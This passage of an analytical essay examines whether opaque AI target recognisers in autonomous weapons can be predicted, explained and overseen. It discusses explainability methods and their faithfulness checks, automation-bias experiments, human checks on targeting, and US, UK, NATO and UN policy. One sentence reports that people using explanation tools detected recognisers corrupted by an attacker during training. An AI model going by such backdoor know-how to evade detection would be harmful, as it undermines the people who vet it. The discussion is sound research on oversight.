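Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. More generally, according to *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), a person who relies on a model has a chance of being right equal to the model's accuracy over "the relevant set of situations". It is difficult to say which situations are relevant.

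Suppose a minibus with a roof rack comes down the road at dusk. In tests, the recogniser correctly identified 99% of all vehicles, 99.6% of minibuses and 94% of vehicles at dusk. The test set contained only four pictures of minibuses with roof racks at dusk. The recogniser got all four right, which supports only the claim that it is right at least 47% of the time in such cases. All of these figures are correct, but they lead to different forecasts for the same minibus. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Narrowing the class excludes cases unlike this minibus, but it can leave almost no data on which to base a forecast.

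Reliabilists call this same difficulty the generality problem. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of someone who believes that they are looking at a computer. The process that produced the belief can be described as visual perception, as visual perception under favourable conditions, or as visual perception under favourable conditions at that exact place and time. These types of process may differ in reliability, and reliabilists must specify which one counts.

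Knowing how a system works can show engineers whether a test result applies to a new case. The older air-defence system responds only to speed and trajectory, so a test on one object is evidence about any other with the same speed and trajectory, whatever its colour or the time of day. If engineers knew that the recogniser ignored lighting and roof racks, they could use the figure for minibuses. Since they do not know this, they have to guess which differences affect the result.

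They can do better than guessing without a complete explanation. They could photograph the same minibus at noon and at dusk, with and without its roof rack, and see whether the label changed. This would show some of what the recogniser responds to without anyone reading its weights. But they can test only the features they think to vary, and the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about statistics. They distinguish finding the probability for one individual from making predictions about many at once, and argue that large numbers help with the second. This is plausible where results keep coming in. If two ways of grouping vehicles gave different forecasts for thousands of them, an observer could eventually tell from the outcomes which forecasts were worse. An army could do this with test images, but in a new campaign it would have few confirmed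 outcomes to learn from, and the crew above the road would still need a probability for a single minibus.

### Success for the wrong reason

The choice of reference class is most dangerous when a system has been right for a reason that holds only by coincidence. William Boothby raised this as a legal question, and the network that learned to recognise birds by their backgrounds showed how it can happen. If the recogniser has learned that vehicles on muddy tracks are military, a thousand correct labels on muddy tracks have tested the same coincidence a thousand times, so they are much weaker evidence than a thousand successes in situations with nothing in common. The crew could not tell from that record that the system would label farmers' vehicles as military when farmers started to use the tracks at harvest time.

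A forecast can be accurate even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. Durán mentions the Ptolemaic model of the heavens, which predicted the positions of planets accurately although it was wrong about how they move. Astronomers could use it because the planets kept moving as they always had. A recogniser that relied on muddy tracks would also work as long as only soldiers drove on them. But wars are much less regular than the motion of planets, because the people in them can change what they do overnight.

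An advocate of relying on the track record can reply that broader tests would expose the coincidence, which is true if the tests include farm lorries on muddy tracks. Wide testing can therefore partly replace knowing the reasons behind a system's decisions when predicting what it will do, and vice versa. The less engineers know about what the recogniser responds to, the more varied their tests have to be.

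### Dogs and their handlers

Some military ethicists accept that soldiers must be able to predict what a weapon will do but deny that they need an explanation to do so. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) argues that soldiers need to know when a weapon will work and when it will not, and that they learn this in training without becoming engineers. Holland Michel had pointed out that nobody can know in advance exactly what an autonomous drone will do when it maps a network of tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels. He thinks it is more useful to ask whether people can predict what a system will do if it meets a particular situation.

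Wood argues that for weapons such as the munition, which attack without supervision, explanations have no value during the flight because nobody is there to read them. He says an explanation before launch would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light that might affect the result. That list would be too long to use, and shortening it might leave out the factor that mattered. He adds that opacity is less troubling where mistakes are unlikely anyway, such as with AI pilots in fighter-jet dogfights.

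Wood recommends familiarity instead of explanations, and he compares an opaque system to a combat dog. A handler cannot read the dog's mind but learns when it will obey and when it may misbehave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, including sniffing for food that might be there and sniffing for food that Buddy knows is there. An animal psychologist might explain dog behaviour better than Wood can but be worse at predicting what Buddy will do next.

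The comparison with dogs works for systems that people use for years. A handler watches one dog in thousands of situations, and the dog gives visible signs of what it is about to do. The munition explodes on its first attack, and beforehand its crew sees only a label and a confidence score. Unlike dogs, all copies of the munition behave alike because their weights are fixed, so crews could pool their experience, but they would still have to find out afterwards which labels were right. Familiarity gained on one front is also a kind of track record, and it raises the same question about which new cases resemble the old ones.

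Wood's other example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship with an advanced air-defence system, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Engineers could in principle have explained that system completely. Wood blames the disaster on overconfidence, a poor interface and bad cooperation between units. An explainable system can therefore still contribute to a disaster, but the case does not show that soldiers can safely do without explanations.

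Wood also concedes that explanations help the engineers who design a system and the people who have to find out why it went wrong. A weapons reviewer does much the same work, looking for failures before a crew encounters them. So even if Wood is right about the crew, the reviewer has reason to want explanations.

### Answering for a mistake

Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that the law requires reasons as well as results. A police officer has to state the evidence for an arrest, and a judge writes an opinion to justify a ruling. In war, too, the legality of an attack often depends on whether the attacker's explanation is true.

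Sullivan's argument is most convincing about civilians who take part in the fighting and lose their protection while they do. According to the US Navy's legal handbook, international law does not define direct participation, so combatants must judge honestly from the available facts. Sullivan asks how a commander can do that if the software does not show which facts led it to mark someone. He has the same worry about proportionality. Germany has said that military advantage cannot be calculated in the abstract, and if software tried to do so anyway, the commander could not see how it had weighed that advantage against civilian deaths. The duty to verify a target raises the same problem, because it is hard to verify a conclusion without knowing what information it came from.

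The problem is more serious when nobody can check the output independently. If a recogniser draws a box around a tank, an officer can look at the picture and see a tank. The officer then has a reason for the attack that does not depend on how the recogniser works. If a program marks a man as a fighter because of his phone records and movements, the officer may have no other grounds for attacking him. Even with a 99% success rate, the officer would know roughly how many names on the list were wrong, but would have no facts about this man to examine or for a court to review later. The crew of the munition is in a similar position, since nobody looks at the vehicle before the attack.

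Sullivan predicts that the rush to adopt systems that nobody understands will "inexorably lead to catastrophe", but his argument does not establish this. It shows that commanders may be unable to account for particular decisions, but it does not show how many of those decisions would be wrong. Sullivan also allows that such systems may identify targets more accurately than people do. *“Just” accuracy?* makes the same distinction for hospitals, arguing that when software helps to decide who gets medical resources, accuracy alone is not enough because fair procedure requires an explanation.

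Investigators also want reasons so that they can prevent the same thing from happening again. After the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses, investigators could point to poor testing, cryptic error messages and the lack of a back-up that would have made a software failure harmless. Engineers who do not know why the munition attacked a minibus can often still remove that error by retraining the recogniser with more pictures of minibuses and checking that it has gone. But they cannot tell which related errors remain. If the roof rack caused the error, the new version might recognise minibuses correctly and still attack ambulances that carry ladders on their roofs.

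### Human minds are opaque too

Critics of these demands reply that people cannot explain themselves either. Molly Kovite, a legal adviser at the American Red Cross, makes this argument in *I, Black Box* (2019). She describes an experiment in which students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. They explained their choice by saying they liked the box or their mothers used Tide, and none mentioned the words.

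In another experiment, people looked at photographs of two women and said which they found more attractive. The experimenter then took one photograph away and asked them to explain their choice, but sometimes left them with the photograph of the woman they had rejected. They noticed the switch only 25% of the time. Otherwise, they readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

Kovite finds the same weakness in war. In 2011 American soldiers in Afghanistan called in an air attack on girls cutting grass with sickles, whom they had mistaken for armed men building a fighting position. The soldiers had come under attack in that area every day for a week, which probably made them readier to see weapons. In 2015 American forces struck a hospital in Kunduz and killed about 40 civilians. Before the strike, one of the aircrew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The man directing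 them from the ground answered that the people were hostile because the Taliban controlled the compound, which assumed the thing in question.

Kovite's evidence undermines the idea that a soldier's account of his own reasoning is reliable, but it does not show that armies can accept black boxes. Her conclusion concerns explainable AI, which she thinks could become easier to understand and correct than people if research on it succeeds. The munition's recogniser is not explainable, so her argument gives it little support. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* offers its defenders a more useful point. It reports the view that demanding more explanation from AI than from doctors, who often act on intuition, is a double standard.

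The usual answer is that others can question and correct people, and that people's mistakes are familiar. Questioning is the weakest of these reasons because it may not reveal why a soldier fired, but it can establish what he saw, what he heard on the radio and whether anyone raised a doubt. Kovite reports that people correctly identify what influenced them when the influence was noticeable and seemed likely to matter. A soldier who had heard a warning about a white van that morning would probably mention it, but he would be much less likely to mention that he had been afraid all week.

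People are not clearly easier to correct than machines either. Armies can teach soldiers about sickles, but Heller's evidence about naval officers suggests that training does little to remove some biases. Engineers can change the software in every munition at once if they have found the fault.

The best part of the answer is that human errors are familiar, which makes them easier to predict. Commanders know from experience that frightened people see threats that aren't there and that tired people miss things. They can plan for this by resting their troops or requiring a second observer before an attack. Nobody would have guessed from experience that a few stickers could make a program read a stop sign as a different sign. But familiarity does not make human errors rare, and the girls in Afghanistan were victims of a familiar one. If human observers misidentified 16 vehicles in 100 and the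 recogniser misidentified one in 100, a commander could reasonably prefer the recogniser despite its stranger errors, as long as there was good evidence that the lower figure applied to that road.

### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, defend the widespread aversion to autonomous weapons with two objections. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, so a machine cannot replicate it. The second is that even if a machine always made the same choices as a good person, it could not make them for the right reasons, so its decisions would be morally deficient in at least one respect.

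A human case illustrates the second objection. A soldier shoots an enemy combatant, a lawful target, purely because he hates the man's ethnic group. The outcome is the same as if he had fired to protect his unit, but many people would think he had done something worse. The munition has no hatred, but it also has no intention of protecting anyone.

Neither 100% accuracy nor transparency would answer this objection. An engineer can read every line of the older air-defence rule, but that system has no more moral reasons than the recogniser has. Purves and his co-authors are therefore objecting to all autonomous weapons, whether or not they are black boxes. Their conclusion is also limited, because a weapon whose decisions are deficient in one respect might still be the better choice overall if it killed far fewer civilians.

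One reply is that only the reasons of the people who use a weapon count, because the weapon itself does not act. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, hold that machines "execute processes" rather than decide or choose. This answers the objection fairly well for a guided missile, because the crew has a reason to attack the truck it has picked. The munition's crew has a reason to attack military vehicles on a stretch of road, but no reason specific to any one vehicle. If they also do not know what makes the recogniser select a vehicle, they cannot say exactly what they have decided to attack, and to that extent opacity has some moral significance.

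Smart, James and colleagues reach a related conclusion about machine learning in general. They argue that even if reliability can justify believing an output, it cannot provide the moral justification that some uses require. In their view, people have to provide that justification through a "moral wrapper" of sound procedures around the machine.

### Judgement in place of explanation

In a July 2026 paper, Wood and Rebera look for such safeguards in the character of commanders. They think a good commander notices things that nobody could put into a rulebook. In their example, an enemy soldier who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine is a lawful target, and software could identify him correctly, but a person might see a reason not to kill him. They propose that commanders apply the same trained intuition to opaque systems and learn to sense where those systems are reliable.

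They are more cautious than Wood was in 2024. Because opacity carries so many risks, they say, commanders should by default use people or a more predictable program instead of an opaque system, unless the opaque system is a clear improvement. They discuss an autonomous weapon with an opaque object recogniser, much like the munition. Its users may not know what mistakes it could make or why, so they may be unable to set limits that would prevent those mistakes. They come close to conceding that familiarity is not enough for such a weapon.

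The paper's most original idea is that judgement is a resource that runs out. A commander facing an attack on several fronts can make only so many sound decisions before fatigue sets in. If she expects to exhaust her judgement, and neither people nor simpler programs can relieve her, she may hand some tasks to opaque systems, such as analysing surveillance data or intercepting incoming missiles and drones. A commander who knows little about a system should restrict where and when it operates, and one who knows too little should not use it. Superiors should take the decision away from anyone who lacks the judgement to make it.

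The default against deployment is sensible, since it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the black box. The rest is harder to apply, because tired people are poor judges of how tired they are, and the superiors who could step in are also overloaded in this scenario. Wood and Rebera also suggest that a commander who has delegated tasks should end the day with almost no judgement left, because otherwise she delegated more than she had to. That would leave her with too little judgement to handle a night attack.

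People develop intuition about a machine by seeing what it does and learning whether it was right, but the munition's crew may seldom learn whether it was right. Wood and Rebera offer no evidence that commanders of good character predict opaque systems better than others do. An army could test this intuition by showing experienced crews new images, asking them to forecast the recogniser's labels, and counting how often they foresaw its mistakes.

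## Can explanations or human operators catch the errors?

Engineers have several tools for finding out what a neural network responds to. If one worked well on the munition's recogniser, a reviewer might discover before deployment that the recogniser relies on muddy tracks or roof racks. Armies can also use the recogniser only for decision support, so that an operator has to approve each attack. Researchers have tested both safeguards, though rarely on systems with accuracy as high as 99%.

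### How the explanation methods work

The most common tool for images is a heat map, also called a saliency map, which colours a photograph according to how much each part of it influenced the label. To make the simplest kind, a program uses the same calculus as in training, but it leaves the weights alone and works out how the "military" score would change if each pixel changed slightly. If the recogniser were a formula with only two inputs,

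score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

the map would consist of the two weights, because w₁ is the amount by which the score rises when x₁ rises by one.

In a real network, a pixel's effect varies. Once a clearly visible gun barrel has pushed the score close to its maximum, making the barrel slightly fainter changes almost nothing, so a simple map leaves it dark even though the barrel determined the label. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this gradient saturation. A method called integrated gradients avoids the problem by starting from a blank image, fading the photograph in and adding up each pixel's effect along the way. The engineer has to choose the blank image. If it is black, the method gives no influence to black pixels, such as those in a vehicle's tyres, because they never change as the photograph fades in. Grad-CAM, another popular method, measures influence in one of the network's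 last layers and produces a coarser patch of colour, perhaps over the front half of a truck.

If a map highlights the mud under a truck, an engineer can test the recogniser on photographs of farm lorries on mud. A map that highlights a minibus's roof is less useful, because it shows which part of the image influenced the recogniser's output but not which feature of that part was responsible. A crew could not tell from the map whether a ladder would have the same effect as a roof rack.

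Counterfactual explanations show what change to an image would alter its label, such as removing a minibus's roof rack. An engineer can confirm one by running the recogniser on an edited photograph, but the result holds only for that picture, and many other changes might have had the same effect. A program that searches for the smallest change that alters the label may find a faint scatter of altered pixels that would never occur on a real road.

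Engineers could also replace the recogniser with a model simple enough to read, such as a rule that labels a vehicle "military" if it has tracks and a turret. As with the older air-defence rule, anyone could predict its answer for an untested vehicle. But a camera records pixels, so another program, probably a neural network, would have to find the tracks and turret in them. Engineers could instead train a readable model to imitate the black box, but its rules would describe only the imitation. If the two models gave the same label on 95% of images, they would disagree on 5%, while the recogniser is wrong on only 1%, so the rules might not account for any of its errors.

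Interpretability researchers look inside the network. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so some researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. They try to name each feature by examining the inputs that activate it most strongly. If one feature responded to roof racks, engineers could switch it off and see which vehicles' labels changed. With an accurate list of features, they could predict labels for combinations of features that no test had included.

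### Are the explanations faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what influenced the output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two checks. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing of its training remained. A saliency map that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal. Second, they shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained a network to memorise them. This network can only guess on new pictures, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the true labels.

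Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change however many layers were random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, because the numbers in the map changed but the outline of a bird was still visible after much of the network had become random. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that many methods produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for a network that could not recognise digits. A crew looking at a neat outline of a truck might conclude that the recogniser had not relied on the mud, when the outline came from the photograph and had little to do with the recogniser.

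Passing these checks shows that a map depends on the network, but not that the map is right. Researchers have since tried to measure faithfulness directly, often by deleting the pixels that a map ranks highest and seeing how fast the network's score falls. But a photograph with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training set, and the score may fall for that reason alone. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers retrained networks after deleting the pixels and found that several methods did about as well as a random ranking. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a comparison in which the ranking of six methods changed with what replaced the deleted pixels. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the method that scores highest on one measure often scores lowest on another, so researchers should use several measures and report where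 the results differ.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions whose features, or the pattern of their activity, were fixed at random. The random versions scored about as well as the trained ones, both for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and for changing a network's behaviour by editing features (0.73 against 0.72). The trained features may still mean something, but the usual measures cannot show that they do.

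Weapons reviewers in 2026 can therefore produce heat maps easily but have no agreed way of checking them. Lindelauf and Meerveld, who both work on data science for the Dutch defence ministry, add in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025) that explanations of object-detection models often get worse when the data change, but they give no measurements. Miklai reports in *Black Box paradox* that Grad-CAM maps help military personnel judge whether a target is legitimate, but he is summarizing another researcher's work and includes no results.

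A doubtful map can still be useful if reviewers treat it as a hint. If it highlights the mud, they can photograph trucks on mud, and the recogniser's labels for those photographs count as evidence whether or not the map was faithful. If the map was wrong, they have lost only an afternoon. A map that highlights only the truck is dangerous because reviewers may then decide not to take the photographs.

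### What people learn from explanations

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can predict an AI's decisions from heat maps. They showed 200 participants line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A heat map on each graph highlighted the part of the line that the AI had supposedly used. Because the researchers had designed the AI, they knew the correct map and could make the displayed one 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more.

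People predicted less accurately with maps that were 70% or 55% correct than with perfect ones, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect maps, only some participants did well above chance. Some who predicted accurately still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, so they would have had no warning if the two patterns had led to different answers. These were volunteers with very little practice, and an engineer who had worked with the munition's recogniser for months would probably do better.

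DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* programme, the largest military effort to make AI explainable, ran for four years and ended in 2021. It aimed to produce systems that could explain their reasoning and convey "how they will behave in the future", which a commander needs for a forecast. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, the programme's manager, Turek, summarised user studies with about 12,700 participants, including about 1,900 supervised by researchers. People preferred systems that gave explanations, but explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for the help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Turek also reported that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. That would be ideal for the munition, but his slides do not give the size of the effect.

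Some of the programme's projects did help people predict a system. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare gave radiologists examples chosen to teach them how a program detected collapsed lungs. The radiologists could then predict the program's answer better than they could diagnose the condition. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which explanations helped people judge when an AI would do well or badly. They also performed better alongside it, but did not improve significantly without explanations. The team also had to overcome what it called "impressively wrong" ideas about how the AI worked.

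Researchers on one project found that the most accurate models need not be the hardest to explain, contrary to DARPA's initial assumption. They compared the evidence behind a recogniser's label with the evidence from its training and used the comparison to correct mistakes, which raised accuracy on a set of aircraft photographs from 87.5% to 88.9%. In another project, a person using an explanation tool was better than the automated systems of 2020 at finding recognisers that an attacker had corrupted during training.

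These results are more encouraging for engineers and reviewers than for crews. A reviewer can spend a week on one puzzling label. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes an experiment in which players of a fast strategy game gained nothing from explanations of an AI's actions because they had too little attention to spare for them. The survey also cites a study in which people liked visual explanations but did significantly worse with them.

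### Better decisions or more agreement?

An operator looking at a truck on a screen has to decide whether the system's label for that truck is wrong. Explanations have sometimes helped with such decisions. In a video-search experiment described in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), people improved significantly only when the AI's answers came with accurate explanations. They did worse with inaccurate explanations than with none, so the faithfulness of explanations matters to operators as well as engineers. Vasconcelos et al. (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In one of their studies, participants valued explanations more when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to understand. By that reasoning, a heat map that takes longer to interpret than the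 photograph will not make an operator more careful.

Other experiments found that explanations mainly made people more likely to accept the AI's answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model. Participants relied on the AI more, but their average accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Those who saw persuasive explanations were also slower, and fewer of them outperformed the AI than among participants who saw only its prediction or a neutral explanation.

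*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a better result, with explanations raising the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. But the experiment gave no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. When advice is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will tend to improve their scores, even if they catch no more of its mistakes. To learn whether explanations would stop a wrongful attack, researchers therefore have to report separately what people do when the AI is wrong.

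Working with an AI does not necessarily make people better at checking its answers either. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) studied 1,200 people identifying biological species from pictures and found that they were more accurate with AI help but not significantly better afterwards. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, notes that people working with an AI often do better than people alone but no better than the AI alone.

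### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both in a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

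In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then follow or ignore it. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still undergoing testing. They also randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

How often people changed their answers after AI advice depended on their knowledge of AI and experience with it. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern is plausible, but the differences are small and few participants had a strong background. Only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Half the recommendations were right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

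Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both percentages are shares of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, according to the study's statistical model.

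Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That seems too high, because only about half the trials had correct advice, so people would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The figure probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The researchers cautiously suggest that the cadets followed bad advice less often because of their training. But the cadets were also better at the task. They correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft, while the public identified 52%, which is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, which weakens this objection, but it cannot separate the effect of training from other differences between West Point cadets and the public.

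Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively tested", even though the researchers had made it wrong as often as the other adviser. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be in ordinary life, but in the experiment the description did not indicate greater accuracy. A crew that had heard about the recogniser's 99% score could make the same mistake by trusting it on a road where the score did not apply.

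### Why rare errors get through

Making a system more accurate can make its operator less likely to catch its errors. People stay alert when advice is wrong half the time, but an operator whose system is wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance of seeing no errors in the first hundred recommendations, and may finish a training course without seeing one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

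If a decision-support system makes 1,000 recommendations to attack and 10 are wrong, an operator who catches half of the wrong ones still approves five. If the operator also mistakenly rejects 2% of the 990 correct ones, the army loses about 20 valid targets. The operator's check raises the share of correct attacks from 99% to about 99.5%.

Judged by accuracy, though, the operator has made things worse. Approving everything would have given 990 correct decisions out of 1,000, and the operator makes about 975. But accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, and few commanders would. For them, the question is whether preventing one wrongful attack is worth losing about four valid targets. That price rises as the system improves, if the operator's habits stay the same:

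| Wrong recommendations in 1,000 | Errors caught | Errors left | Valid targets lost | Valid targets lost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 18 | about 0.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | about 20 | about 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 20 | about 40 |

Experience will discourage the operator from rejecting more recommendations. With 10 wrong recommendations in 1,000, only five of the operator's roughly 25 rejections will be justified. If superiors review the rejections afterwards, they will tell the operator four times out of five that the target was valid.

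Deferring to the machine can be reasonable. In the 2024 comparison with Maven, human analysts identified 84% of objects correctly. If an operator with that accuracy judged each of the 1,000 recommendations independently and rejected every one that looked wrong, the operator would catch about eight of the ten errors but also reject about 158 valid targets. The system would be right in about 95% of their disagreements. Overruling the system can also kill people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the air-defence system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

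An operator therefore needs information from outside the picture. A radio report that a school bus had just turned onto the road would be enough to catch the error, as would a map that marked the building as a clinic. People can also recognise some things that mislead a network, such as stickers on a stop sign. A heat map could help by showing that the network had based its label on the mud, but only if the operator had reason to trust it.

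### Time to check

One of the Israeli officers who spoke to +972 Magazine about Lavender said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military, which denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives, said its rules required analysts to examine every target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions. Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that reports of approvals within seconds were "likely incorrect". Citing a later Washington Post article, they say Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. They do not examine the evidence further there, and the accounts still conflict.

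Twenty seconds is sometimes enough. Participants in the aircraft experiments had less time, but in the easier rounds the picture showed everything they needed. The case against a man on a list, however, may rest on months of phone records and movements, which nobody can assess in twenty seconds. If the officer's account is accurate, his check could reveal that the system had marked a woman by mistake, but not that a man it had marked was a civilian.

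A human check makes the approved attacks more accurate only if the operator rejects wrong recommendations more often than correct ones. An operator who rejects 2% of both reduces the number of attacks, but 99% of the approved ones will still be correct. An operator who approves everything changes neither the number of attacks nor their accuracy. Both operators would satisfy a rule that a person must approve each attack. The munition in the example lacks this check because its crew approves only the launch.

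An army could use exercises to measure the two rejection rates for a decision-support system. If one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, operators would have to judge about 3,000 to see 30 errors, so trainers would probably have to plant extra ones. But operators who expect planted errors will check more carefully than they would at the end of a long shift in a war, so the exercise would overstate how many errors they catch.

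## What have governments agreed to require?

An army can test its operators in an exercise with planted errors and its recogniser on a set of images, but somebody still has to decide which results are good enough. In 1996, states set such a standard for scattered mines by limiting how many may fail to self-destruct. They have set no such limit for weapons that use machine learning. National policies instead name qualities that a system should have. Three years of United Nations talks produced a similar list, but states dropped it before adopting a text in September 2026.

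### National policies

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The 2023 version requires that weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing must show that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments", including against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get input from an operator.

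The directive also applies the Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI. The "reliable" principle requires every system to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and the department to test it within those uses for as long as it is in service. The "traceable" principle goes beyond what engineers usually mean by traceability, because it requires the relevant staff to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology".

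Britain's defence ministry set out its principles in 2022 in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. Under these principles, AI systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", and the people who deal with them must "appropriately" understand both the systems and their outputs. NATO's 2021 principles are close to the American ones on reliability. They combine explainability and traceability in a single principle that AI should be "appropriately understandable and transparent".

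None of these policies sets a numerical threshold or lists predictability as a separate principle. The nearest equivalent is the American phrase "function as anticipated". All of the policies would require the munition's makers to state its intended use, perhaps daylight flights over open roads, and test it under those conditions, which would already be better than a 99% score alone.

The word "appropriate" lets the officials who approve the weapon decide how much understanding is required. This is reasonable because a program that sorts metal brackets needs less scrutiny than one that selects targets. But two officials could read the same policy and the same test results for the munition and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the rules.

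### Who decides what is reliable enough?

A public dispute in early 2026 showed how much such words leave open. The US Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, wanted to use Anthropic's language model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, one of them fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons, though he thought the weapons might prove critical to national defence. He also said that Anthropic had offered to help the department make the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

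The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He objected to a company dictating how the department made operational decisions. The department did not reply that the models were reliable enough, and on these statements the two sides disagreed mainly about who should judge what current models could do.

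Amodei's claim is plausible because a language model's answers can vary from one run to the next. But he gave no error rate and did not say what result would change his mind, so outsiders cannot tell when the claim would stop being true. The claim also does not apply directly to the munition, whose recogniser does one narrow task and always gives the same image the same label.

### From "anticipated" to "predictable"

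The United Nations talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that also includes the 1996 limits on mines. In 2023 its members told a Group of Governmental Experts to agree on elements for an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty. The group works by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties can block a text. Its Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the draft after each round of talks.

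The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. States were to make sure that those responsible could adequately anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They were also to learn a weapon's capabilities and limits through testing, including realistic simulations. Real-time learning was not to change a weapon's mission significantly without human intervention. The text did not contain the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" or "explainable".

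Together these provisions covered much of what the ICRC calls predictability in the broad sense, which concerns outcomes. The munition would have met several of them because its weights are fixed, it attacks once, and its crew can restrict it to one stretch of road for one afternoon. The December text did not require anyone to know why the recogniser labels a vehicle "military", as long as they could foresee the consequences of its labels.

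The Chair's draft final report went out on 7 July, according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a paragraph in the draft that required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate. The functions that identify, select and attack targets had to be "adequately predictable and reliable". Campaigners at the talks welcomed the terms as "reinstated", so earlier versions evidently included them too.

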